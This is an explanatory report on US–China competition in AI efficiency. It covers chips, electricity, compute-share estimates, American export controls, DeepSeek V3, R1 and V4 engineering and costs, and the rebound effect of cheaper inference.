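# The US–China competition in AI efficiency and its bearing on energy and compute strategy

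## How efficiency, chips and electricity limit a country's AI

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and since about 2024 they have competed on efficiency as well as quality. Efficiency here means how much useful work a country's AI systems do for the chips and electricity they use. American companies design the fastest AI chips, and the US government restricts their sale to China. China uses about twice as much electricity as the United States, and its developers, short of chips, have become known for models that cost little to run. Officials in both countries treat savings in computing or power as a national advantage. It is unclear how far such savings can make up for the chips China cannot buy or the power American grids cannot deliver.

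A large AI model consists of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. Developers set their values by training, which means running the model over huge quantities of text and other data and adjusting the parameters a little after each batch to improve the model's predictions. A single training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model to answer a request. The model produces its answer in tokens, each about the length of a short word or part of one, and goes through its parameters again for every new token. A developer pays for a training run once, but inference recurs with every request. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, puts inference at roughly two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026.

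Both jobs run on AI accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Huawei's Ascend series, which perform many simple operations at the same time. An accelerator's speed depends on its memory as well as on how many operations it can perform per second. To produce each token, it has to fetch parameters from memory, and it often sits idle while it waits. Makers therefore stack high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast and expensive, right beside the processor. Large models also run across many accelerators, so the links between chips can slow the whole group.

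### Four meanings of efficiency

People use "efficiency" for at least four different quantities, and progress on one is no proof of progress on the others.

Compute per training run is the number of operations a developer uses to build a model of a given ability. "Compute" can also mean the capacity to perform operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen; EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* reproduces the figure. At eight months, a developer can match last year's model with about 35% of last year's compute. Even so, training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch data that Heffernan cites, because companies used the compute they saved, and much more,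 to build stronger models. Economists call this the rebound effect: when something becomes cheaper, people use more of it, sometimes enough to cancel the saving.

Compute per token measures the work of running a model after training. A common rule of thumb is two operations for each parameter that takes part in producing a token, so a smaller model takes less compute to run. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, does about as well on several benchmarks, thanks to careful pruning and selection of its training data. By the rule of thumb, its 32 billion parameters require about 64 billion operations per token. The two models may still differ on other tasks.

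The number of tokens produced per unit of electricity also depends on hardware. It equals the operations a chip can perform per joule, divided by the operations each token needs, multiplied by the fraction of the chip's top speed reached in practice. Software developers can lower the operations per token, while chip designers raise the operations per joule by about 1.34 times a year, according to Heffernan. The fraction of top speed reached varies widely. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each involves 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new ones. Under that load, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of its older H200, a far bigger advantage than their top speeds suggest, because capacity depends heavily on memory and chip-to-chip links. The Russian technology site ixbt.com, which described the index in *Совокупная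 мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reported that when Epoch checked the calculation against a real model, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput.

The cost of a task to the user is the number of tokens it takes times the price per token. Suppose an old model needs 100 units of compute per token and answers a question in 1,000 tokens. Its successor needs only 50 units per token but generates 6,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, so it uses three times as much compute per task. If the seller also halves the price per token, the customer still pays three times as much. Developers can also spend extra compute on training a small model for longer, then recover it over billions of tokens that each need less compute.

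The price a provider charges for a token can differ from what it spends on chips, buildings, electricity and staff to produce it. A company with few rivals can charge far more than its cost, and one that wants customers can charge less. A provider that runs out of chips may raise prices even though its cost per token has not changed. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes American businesses that move routine work to cheap open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run) and keep the expensive leading models for the hardest jobs. Those businesses are responding to prices, so their choice is weak evidence about which model uses less electricity.

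### Compute-bound and energy-bound countries

The rate at which a country does AI work equals the work its systems do per unit of energy times the power they draw. That power cannot exceed what the country's chips would draw if all of them ran or what the country can deliver to them, whichever is smaller.

AI output = work per gigawatt × the smaller of (chip capacity, power supply)

American researchers have since proposed a similar national statistic, Gross Domestic Intelligence. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips, equivalent to 15 million Nvidia H100s, together needed over 10 gigawatts (GW), about twice the consumption of New York City. That is roughly 700 watts per H100-equivalent, a unit that lets analysts add up different chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines it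 as a chip's top speed in 8-bit operations divided by that of the H100.

In a hypothetical example, Country A owns chips that could draw 10 GW but can supply them with only 6 GW, and it does 2.5 units of work per gigawatt. Country B can supply 20 GW, but its chips can draw only 3 GW, and it does 1 unit of work per gigawatt.

| Situation | Output of A | Output of B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.5 × 6 = 15 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 5 to 1 |
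| Each adds 10 GW of supply | 2.5 × 10 = 25 | 3 | about 8 to 1 |
| Each doubles its stock of the same chips | 15 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Better software doubles work per gigawatt in both | 30 | 6 | 5 to 1 |
| Better software doubles it in B alone | 15 | 6 | 2.5 to 1 |

Country A is energy-bound: it has more chips than it can power, so additional chips of the same kind would go unused. Better chips would help because they do more work per gigawatt. Country B is compute-bound, so more power alone would not help it. To match A's 15 units at B's present efficiency, B would need 15 GW of chips, five times its current stock. It already has the electricity to run them.

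A software gain that reaches both countries leaves the ratio at 5 to 1 and widens the absolute gap from 12 units to 24. It can still matter a great deal to B. If a valuable job, such as training a model that can do a programmer's work, takes 5 units, B can now do it when it couldn't before. Efficiency lets a country with few chips reach a fixed goal sooner, though its rival will usually have reached it first and moved on to something larger.

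A gain that B keeps to itself does narrow the ratio, so it matters a good deal whether such gains stay private. Brookings' *Interwoven frontiers* argues that they mostly will not, because AI researchers in the two countries read and build on each other's published work. The same essay illustrates rebound with American data centres. Their electricity use stayed nearly flat between about 2005 and 2016, because better machines offset the growth in their number, then more than doubled from 2017 to 2023 as companies took up machine learning. Power demand has kept growing since then despite better accelerators. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compiled data on 500 systems and found that their performance doubled every nine months while their power needs doubled every year.

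The United States and China resemble the invented countries up to a point. Rhodium Group calls energy supply and transmission the binding constraint on AI data centres outside China, and finds that US chip restrictions keep China's total AI computing power well below America's. The invented gap in work per gigawatt is also close to one published estimate. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* cites the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, who estimate that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's. That would give a Chinese data centre 40% of the compute of an American one using the same power.

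A single number for electricity supply simplifies real grids, where one American site may wait years for a connection while another has power to spare. National totals for data-centre electricity use are also a poor guide to AI computing capacity. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* puts data-centre consumption in 2024 at 184 to 231 terawatt-hours in the United States and 140 in China, or an average draw of 21 to 26 GW against 16. This gap is much narrower than the one in AI chips because the totals include the servers behind email, shopping and video.

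### How much of the world's AI compute each country has

The best current estimates, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, are that 72% of the AI compute supplied to the world since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains that nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so customs records show where they go next. China received 18% of the chips but only about 10% of the compute, because many of its chips are older or weaker models. The American lead has also grown. According to Epoch figures relayed in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, the United States took 60 to 63% of new compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

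These shares describe where chips are, and they need several corrections, not all in the same direction. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, so China uses more than it houses. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips made up roughly a fifth of China's supply in November 2026. Smuggled chips are harder to count. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of all China's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The American share counts chips in warehouses the same as chips with power. In the invented example, A's chips could do 25 units of work against B's 3, a lead of more than 8 to 1, but A's lead in actual output is 5 to 1.

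Comparing chips by top speed probably understates the American lead in inference. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, supplied about 73% of the world's inference capacity by mid-2026 on Epoch's index, but only half of its compute measured by top speed. Chinese laboratories can get Blackwell chips only by renting or smuggling them, according to ChinaTalk. Epoch had earlier estimated, from known chip clusters in May 2025, that the United States had about three-quarters of compute and China 15%. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treated such Chinese figures as lower bounds because China discloses little about its facilities. None of these corrections looks large enough to put China ahead.

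Some Chinese figures put China ahead of the United States. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) cites a white paper that gives China 39% of the world's "intelligent computing capacity" and the United States 31%. The white paper comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank under the industry ministry that has published an index of computing power for several years. Much of the difference from Epoch's figures is probably due to what CAICT counts. CAICT's *中国算力发展指数白皮书* (2023) adds up all the servers shipped in China over six years, 20.9 million ordinary ones and 820,000 for AI, and puts China's share of the world's total computing power at 33%. Its *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书* (2025) repeats the count a year on and reaches 31%.

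A six-year total of shipments includes old and idle machines, as well as those shipped before American controls, when Chinese companies could buy what they liked. The totals in these two editions stop at the end of 2022 and of 2023, before most of the American building boom, and Epoch's count begins at about the point where they end. When CAICT ranks countries by the capacity installed in data centres, China comes second in both editions. China's National Data Administration also ranked China second in June 2026, as CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reported.

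Definitions of AI computing power also vary widely within China. China's industry ministry counted 90 exaflops (90 billion billion operations per second) of "intelligent computing power" at the end of 2024, as cited by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). For the same year, the market researchers IDC and the server maker Inspur counted 725, according to the journalist 谷. The National Data Administration counted 1,590 at the end of 2025. China could not have expanded its AI computing power nearly eighteenfold in a year, so the ministry and the data administration must have measured different things.

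### American chip controls, 2022 to 2024

China is short of chips partly because the United States has deliberately restricted its supply. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began to require licences to sell China chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for computing speed and one for the rate at which chips exchange data. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both. The same rule restricted the machines that Chinese factories need to make advanced chips, and the help that American engineers could give them. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which matched the originals' speed for AI work but had slower links between chips, so their sale to China remained legal. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the data-exchange threshold and relied on total processing performance, its measure of chip speed, together with speed per area of silicon. That stopped sales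 of the A800 and H800 as well, and Nvidia designed a much slower chip for China, the H20.

Japan and the Netherlands, home to several of the most important toolmakers, adopted their own equipment controls during 2023. In December 2024 the Bureau added high-bandwidth memory, two dozen more types of chipmaking tool and 140 more companies and organisations to its restrictions. The limits on equipment reduce the number of accelerators that Chinese factories can make and keep those factories on older processes, whose chips do less work per watt. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that because of these controls Huawei and its Chinese competitors cannot produce AI chips at scale, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The rules up to 2024 governed the sale of chips but left renting largely unrestricted, so a Chinese company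 could rent the same chips in another country's data centre.

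## DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the cheap models that put export controls in doubt

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company based in Hangzhou, released a language model called V3 in late December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which works through a problem at length before answering. The company made both models' parameters free to download and published papers on how it had trained them. V3 scored about as well as leading American models of mid-2024 on many tests, yet DeepSeek estimated that training it cost only $5.6 million. The company trained V3 on H800s, Nvidia chips with slower chip-to-chip links that could be sold to China until October 2023. Within days of R1's release, commentators were arguing over whether better engineering had made American chip controls pointless.

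DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, is a hedge fund that trades by algorithm and had experience with large-scale computing. According to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, High-Flyer bought 10,000 Nvidia A100s in 2021, before the United States restricted their export, and spun off DeepSeek in May 2023. Fast traders make money from tiny differences in speed, so the fund already employed engineers who knew how to get the most out of their hardware.

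### How V3 saved compute

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. By the rule of thumb of two operations per parameter, it needs about 74 billion operations per token, compared with about 1.3 trillion if it used them all. This design is called a mixture of experts. In most layers, DeepSeek replaced one large block of parameters with 256 small ones, the experts, and added a shared block that handles every token. A routing function scores how well each expert suits the token, and the model runs only the eight with the highest scores.

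Without correction, a few experts tend to attract most of the tokens, and the GPUs that hold them delay all the others. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a gentler method. DeepSeek added an adjustable number to each expert's score before choosing the top eight. After every training step, it lowered that number for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones.

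A mixture of experts reduces computation but not memory use, since any expert might be needed next. At one byte per parameter, V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, more than eight H800s can hold. DeepSeek therefore spread the model over groups of at least 32 GPUs to read users' requests, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on running DeepSeek's models on Huawei's hardware.

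Memory also limits how many conversations a chip can handle at once. A model uses all the earlier tokens in a conversation to produce the next one, so the server stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in every layer. This cache grows with the conversation and takes up scarce high-bandwidth memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention shrinks the cache by multiplying the model's internal description of each token by a matrix that produces a much shorter list. The server stores that list and a small record of the token's position, then rebuilds the keys and values when needed. Rebuilding takes some extra arithmetic, but the cache shrinks by up to 93.3%, so memory that once held one long conversation can hold up to about fifteen.

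DeepSeek also did most of its heavy multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. An 8-bit number covers only a narrow range of values, so when many numbers share one scale, a single very large one forces the computer to round the small ones away. DeepSeek therefore gave each small block of numbers its own scale. It also found that the H800 kept running totals to only about 14 bits, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test, so it moved the totals into 32-bit storage after every 128 additions. In trial runs on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. Leading American laboratories had been training with 8-bit numbers for some time, according to Patel and colleagues.

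The last set of savings came from using the links between chips more efficiently. Within a server, these links are slower on the H800 than on the H100. In a mixture of experts, each token's data must travel to the GPUs that hold its experts and back, in layer after layer. The links inside DeepSeek's eight-GPU servers carried 160 gigabytes a second and those between servers only 50. Without special measures, the training run would have spent as long on communication as on computing. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers, sent its data to each server once, and used the faster internal links to pass it on. It also ran two streams of data through the model in opposite directions, so that the GPUs could compute on one while the other was in transit. Twenty of the 132 processing units on every H800 were used only to manage this traffic. Ben Thompson, who writes the business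 newsletter Stratechery, noted that programming them this way required DeepSeek's engineers to work below the level of Nvidia's normal software tools.

### How DeepSeek turned V3 into R1

R1 starts from V3's parameters and adds a stage of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, that learned without any worked examples from people. DeepSeek gave the model problems in maths, coding and logic whose answers a computer could check, and had it write 16 answers to each. A program rewarded correct answers in the right format. Each answer's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training made answers with positive scores more likely. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers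 also grew much longer as the model began to check its work and try other approaches.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for R1 DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples and added training on general tasks. The finished model scored 79.8% on AIME against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model. It trailed o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and on short factual questions (30.1% against 47.0%). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because it could not easily use the model from mainland China.

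### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's cost figures are GPU hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| V3 total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1: added to V3 | 147,000 | $294,000 |

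The GPU hours are consistent with the rest of the paper. At 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens, training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU hours. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s supplied about 49,000 GPU hours a day, so the main run lasted 54 days. The rental price is less certain, since DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, but even at $4 an hour the total would be only $11 million.

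*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) also supports the reported GPU hours with an independent calculation. It applied standard formulas to V3's published size and amount of training data and estimated about 2.5 million hours, close to the 2.8 million reported. That makes it unlikely that DeepSeek hid a much larger final run, unless it also misstated how much data it used.

DeepSeek did not publish R1's compute at first. Patel and colleagues called the omission deliberate and suggested that the figure would have shown that DeepSeek had more GPUs than its story implied. After *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, an expanded version reported that DeepSeek had used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1, plus 5,000 GPU hours to prepare data. The added compute was about 5% of V3's. The expanded version also mentions earlier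 experiments on A100s with a smaller model, but doesn't give the hours.

The V3 report states that its figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. The figure also omits staff, data and the purchase of the chips. These costs can be large. Patel and colleagues say that compressed attention alone took a team several months to develop. They estimate that DeepSeek and High-Flyer together had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including some 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They put spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of running them at $944 million. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research on the chip industry and did not publish the evidence for these numbers. Other writers have repeated the estimate, but that is not independent support for it.

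The $5.6 million estimate for V3's training run and the $1.6 billion estimate for DeepSeek's servers could both be right. Fifty thousand chips supply about 438 million GPU hours a year, and V3's run used 0.6% of that. The rest would have gone to experiments, serving customers and High-Flyer's trading.

OpenAI may also have borne some of the cost of DeepSeek's models. On 29 January 2025 it told the *New York Times* that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had "inappropriately distilled" its models, meaning that DeepSeek had trained on their outputs. Gregory Allen's March 2025 report for the Washington think tank CSIS, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, finds the evidence quite strong, since early versions of DeepSeek's models often introduced themselves as ChatGPT. That alone proves little, because by 2024 the web was full of text written by ChatGPT,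 and a model trained on web pages could have picked up the phrase there. If distillation did happen, DeepSeek's budget left out part of what it cost to produce its training data.

American training runs were also cheaper than many headlines implied. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models closest to V3 in quality, cost "a few $10M's" to train. A fair comparison is therefore between V3's $5.6 million and tens of millions. The popular contrast with billions compared the cost of one training run with the entire budgets of American companies.

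### The market fall of 27 January 2025

V3's cost had been public for a month before investors reacted to it. By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* reported that Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17% that day, erasing $589 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss for any company in history. The Nasdaq index fell about 3%. The financial news service MNI listed the power producers Vistra and Constellation Energy and the turbine maker GE Vernova among the stocks hit hard. The sales of these energy stocks make sense only if investors expected cheaper models to need less electricity as well as fewer chips. By March, Nvidia's shares had recovered most of the loss.

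### Whether the controls had failed

The simplest reading was that the controls had not worked. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* described R1 as proof of "how rapidly Beijing can innovate around U.S. hardware restrictions". Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the rules might even be speeding up China's progress, because engineers with few chips have to use them well while their American counterparts can be wasteful. It also warned that broad controls cost American companies sales. Brookings discloses donations from Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, and says that donors do not influence its findings. Carter Price and Brien Alkire of RAND also concluded that chip limits had pushed Chinese firms towards optimisation, though they thought the competition was far from over.

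The claim that export controls failed is weakened by the fact that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which were legal to sell to China for a year after the first controls. According to Allen, American officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip that met only one of the two thresholds for restriction, and that Chinese buyers would meanwhile have to use the V100, from 2017. But Nvidia builds fuses into its chips so that it can switch off faulty parts. It blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their links and sold them as A800s, and the H800 needed only minor redesign. Officials had recognised the problem by December 2022 but did not fix it until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China in the twelve months before the fix exceeded $9 billion, though some of that was for chips that AI developers seldom use.

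Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang, writing in the ChinaTalk newsletter in late January 2025, added that hardware controls work with a delay, because chips already in a data centre keep running. They expected the real test to come when Chinese companies had to replace or expand those data centres while American ones were building sites with hundreds of thousands of chips. They also thought controls would seldom stop a single training run. V3 needed only 2,048 GPUs, whereas AI companies typically spend 60% to 80% of their compute on serving users and other work after training, and a shortage of chips limits that work first. In their view, V3 showed that the 2022 rule was badly drawn, and it was too early to judge the tighter 2023 rule. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) likewise credited DeepSeek's success to gaps and delays in the controls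 and to many small technical gains.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, also from late January, Amodei denied that V3's low cost was unusual. Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before the essay, so an equally good model should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. V3 was also worse than Sonnet, by a margin that Amodei valued at another factor of two. A model that cost an eighth as much as Sonnet would therefore have been normal, and Amodei called V3 "on-trend at best". This argument needs checking against numbers from elsewhere, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and benefits if its rivals cannot buy chips, and Amodei had publicly called for stronger controls a few weeks earlier.

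The argument mostly holds even if costs fall more slowly. Amodei put seven to ten months between V3 and the American models it came close to. At Epoch AI's estimated rate, a halving every eight months, costs would fall over that time by a factor of 1.8 to 2.4, or 3.7 to 4.8 with the allowance for quality. V3 would then be exactly on the trend if Sonnet had cost $20 million to $27 million, which fits the low end of "a few" tens of millions.

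The weak point is the allowance for quality, which is Amodei's own judgement and accounts for half of the result. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 beat Sonnet by 39.2% to 16.0% on AIME, a mathematics exam, but lost by 42.0% to 50.8% on a benchmark of repairs to real software. A reader who cares most about mathematics could reasonably reject the allowance, and V3 would then beat the trend by about a factor of two. That would be a good result for one company, but far too small a gain to count as a break with past progress.

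In a LessWrong forum thread titled *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, one reader raised another objection, asking whether Amodei was deliberately playing down R1-Zero, which the team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark considered more important than R1. The objection has some merit, because R1-Zero learned to reason without examples written by people, and Amodei's trend in training compute leaves out the cost of paying people to write them.

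### Whether scarcity produced the efficiency

Thompson offered the strongest evidence that hardware limits shaped DeepSeek's designs. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he wrote that all of DeepSeek's design decisions "only make sense if you are constrained to the H800". *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) similarly describes aligning each design choice with the limits of the company's hardware. The routing limit and the processing units reserved for communication look like responses to scarce bandwidth.

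But Thompson's claim is too strong for the design as a whole. A mixture of experts saves operations and compressed attention saves memory on any chip, and the H800 has as much memory as the standard H100. American laboratories already trained with 8-bit numbers. Even the work on communication would have been partly useful elsewhere, since many American clusters of H100s had the same 50-gigabyte-per-second connections between servers. Where the H800 was worse, DeepSeek's workarounds recovered lost performance but used about 15% of each chip's processing units. A company with unrestricted chips could have kept the large savings and skipped some of the workarounds.

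In interviews before V3 came out, Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek and co-founded High-Flyer, said that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. He also estimated that Chinese developers needed twice as much computing power to match foreign results, and twice as much again because they made poorer use of data. The restrictions had been in force for well over a year by then, so his estimate suggests that scarcity had not yet made Chinese developers more efficient than American ones.

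Efficiency research also requires chips. Heim and Huang note that DeepSeek had run one of Asia's first clusters of 10,000 A100s and could rent more from cloud providers. They think this supply was probably crucial to finding its efficiency gains by trial and error. Allen notes that High-Flyer was preoccupied with computing efficiency before export controls began, and that American companies were pursuing the same gains because each is worth a great deal of money to them.

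There is some sign of a shift across China as a whole. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky et al., 2026) found that after the October 2022 controls, Chinese researchers increased their relative emphasis on topics such as compressing models and running them cheaply. The paper presents this as an association. OpenAI launched ChatGPT the month after the controls began, and interest in running large models cheaply rose everywhere. Using a relative measure corrects for some of that worldwide rise, but not for other reasons China might have had to specialise in cheap models, such as lower prices at home.

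The chip shortage probably influenced which problems Chinese engineers worked on, but there is little evidence that it made them more efficient overall than they would have been with more chips.

### Who gains when training gets cheaper

More than a year before the argument over DeepSeek, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) modeled how cheaper training methods affect the gap between rich and poor developers. In the model, a company's money buys computing operations at the price of hardware, and its algorithms turn those operations into performance. Better chips or algorithms reduce the money needed for a given level of performance (the access effect) and increase the performance that a given amount of money buys (the performance effect). The access effect lets small developers afford what only the leaders could before, while the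 performance effect lets the leaders develop new capabilities.

Suppose a follower spends $10 million on a training run and a leader spends $100 million. At first, a model that can write short programs costs $40 million to train and one that can manage a large software project costs $400 million, so the leader can build only the first and the follower can build neither. Then both learn a method that cuts costs to a quarter. The follower can now build the first model for $10 million, and the leader can build the second for $100 million. The follower has caught up to where the leader was, but the leader still spends ten times as much.

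Pilz and colleagues describe conditions that change this result. Some tasks have a performance ceiling, which lets followers catch up. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, for example, so leaders gain almost nothing from doing better. In direct contests such as algorithmic trading, a competitor with even a small lead can take most of the profits. Leaders also tend to keep raising their spending, which widens the gap, and to keep their discoveries secret. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about how it built GPT-4 in 2023.

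DeepSeek did the reverse and published nearly everything, which is why Allen thinks its methods could benefit American companies more than Chinese ones. Anyone can copy an algorithm from a paper, but the companies with the most chips can apply it on the largest scale. Heim and Huang drew the same lesson and wrote that Americans should be glad DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,000 H800s and not on 200,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. DeepSeek also released V3's parameters, so a company with a modest budget could run the model without spending the $5.6 million on training.

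If the United States wants export controls to stop China from having any model that can, say, help find software vulnerabilities, cheaper training makes that harder each year. If it wants to keep American models ahead, efficiency gains that both countries share do little harm. Much of the disagreement over DeepSeek came from people assuming different aims for the controls.

### Why cheaper AI can use more electricity

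The investors who sold power companies in January 2025 assumed that a more efficient model would lead to lower demand. That holds only if use grows by less than efficiency does:

electricity used = number of tokens × electricity per token

A service that produces 100 billion tokens a day at one watt-hour per thousand tokens uses 100 megawatt-hours a day. If a new model cuts the energy per token to a quarter, and the lower price leads customers to ask for ten times as many tokens, daily consumption rises to 250 megawatt-hours, 2.5 times what it was. Electricity use would fall only if demand rose less than fourfold.

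Efficiency can raise demand for compute in several ways. Customers who found the old price too high start to buy. Developers use the savings to generate longer answers, such as the thousands of tokens R1 produces when it reasons through a problem. Laboratories put savings in training into larger runs. Amodei wrote that gains in cost efficiency "end up entirely devoted to training smarter models", up to the limit of a company's money.

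Investment rose in the months after R1. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI chips and data centres in 2025, nearly 50% more than in 2024, which was already a record year. Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, also announced large purchases. Amazon's rental price for H100s jumped as customers rushed to run DeepSeek's models, according to Allen, and Patel and colleagues saw the same in the market for H100s and H200s. The rise in rental prices is better evidence of a rebound than the spending plans, because it followed directly from cheap models becoming available, whereas companies had planned much of their 2025 spending before anyone outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek.

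Token counts grew faster than spending. Google said in May 2025 that it was processing 480 trillion tokens a month, up from 9.7 trillion a year earlier, and by October it was processing more than 1,300 trillion. Even if Google's energy per token had fallen tenfold in the year to May, its electricity use for this work would have risen about fivefold. Tokens are an imperfect measure of useful work, since reasoning models produce many that no customer reads and search engines generate summaries that users didn't request, but each one takes electricity. Epoch AI's index of the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The index measures supply, and some of the chips may be idle, but companies are unlikely to have bought so many if cheaper models had reduced the need for them.

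China's shortage of chips limits the rebound there. If every accelerator is already busy, a more efficient model lets the same chips serve more people, but electricity use barely changes and any further demand goes unmet. After R1's success, DeepSeek stopped accepting new users for a time. The company blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thinks it more likely that it had run out of computing capacity. SemiAnalysis found in mid-2025 that DeepSeek kept its token prices low by making customers wait. Processing many requests together on each GPU lowers the cost per token but slows every answer. DeepSeek also limited the text a model could consider at once to 64,000 tokens, among the shortest limits of any large provider. The shortage persisted in 2026, when DeepSeek introduced V4, its next major model. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* cited a finding by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank,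 that DeepSeek lacked the compute to offer V4 at scale.

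## DeepSeek V4 and the price competition with American models

DeepSeek released its V4 models on 24 April 2026, fifteen months after R1. The dispute over R1 had been about how little a company could spend on training. V4 shifted attention to the cost of running a model, and to the claim that cheap inference could improve China's competitive position. According to this argument, if Chinese developers need less compute to answer a request, they can charge less. Customers would then get more work for each dollar, so more of them would use Chinese models and automate jobs that used to cost too much. Businesses outside China would come to rely on those models, and American developers would have to lower their prices to keep customers. That would cut into the profits that pay for their chips, which are America's main advantage.

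Any of these steps can fail even if the others hold. For example, a developer can save compute but keep its prices high, and millions of people can use a cheap model without depending on it.

### How V4 handles long inputs

V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Both accept up to a million tokens at a time, while DeepSeek's service in mid-2025 had a limit of 64,000.

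Long inputs matter most for agents, which are models that carry out a job in many steps, such as opening a file, changing it and running a test. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that the result of each step joins the text the model must take into account at every later step. If an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 5,000 tokens, the conversation ends at a million tokens, but sending the earlier text back to the model at every step adds up to about 99.5 million tokens of rereading. Servers avoid most of that work by caching the earlier tokens, but on a job this long the cache fills the chips' memory.

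V3 had already shortened the record it stored for each token, and V4 also merges the records of neighbouring tokens. In about half of V4's layers, compressed sparse attention combines every four records into one, using a weighted average whose weights depend on the text. A quick scoring step then selects the merged records most relevant to the next token, and the model uses only those. V3.2, DeepSeek's December 2025 model, already had the scoring step but applied it to single tokens, so a million tokens of input gave it a million records to score, compared with 250,000 in V4.

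The remaining layers use heavily compressed attention, which merges 128 tokens into one record. A million tokens become about 7,800 records, few enough for the model to attend to all of them. Both kinds of layer also keep the most recent tokens unmerged, because nearby words tend to matter most.

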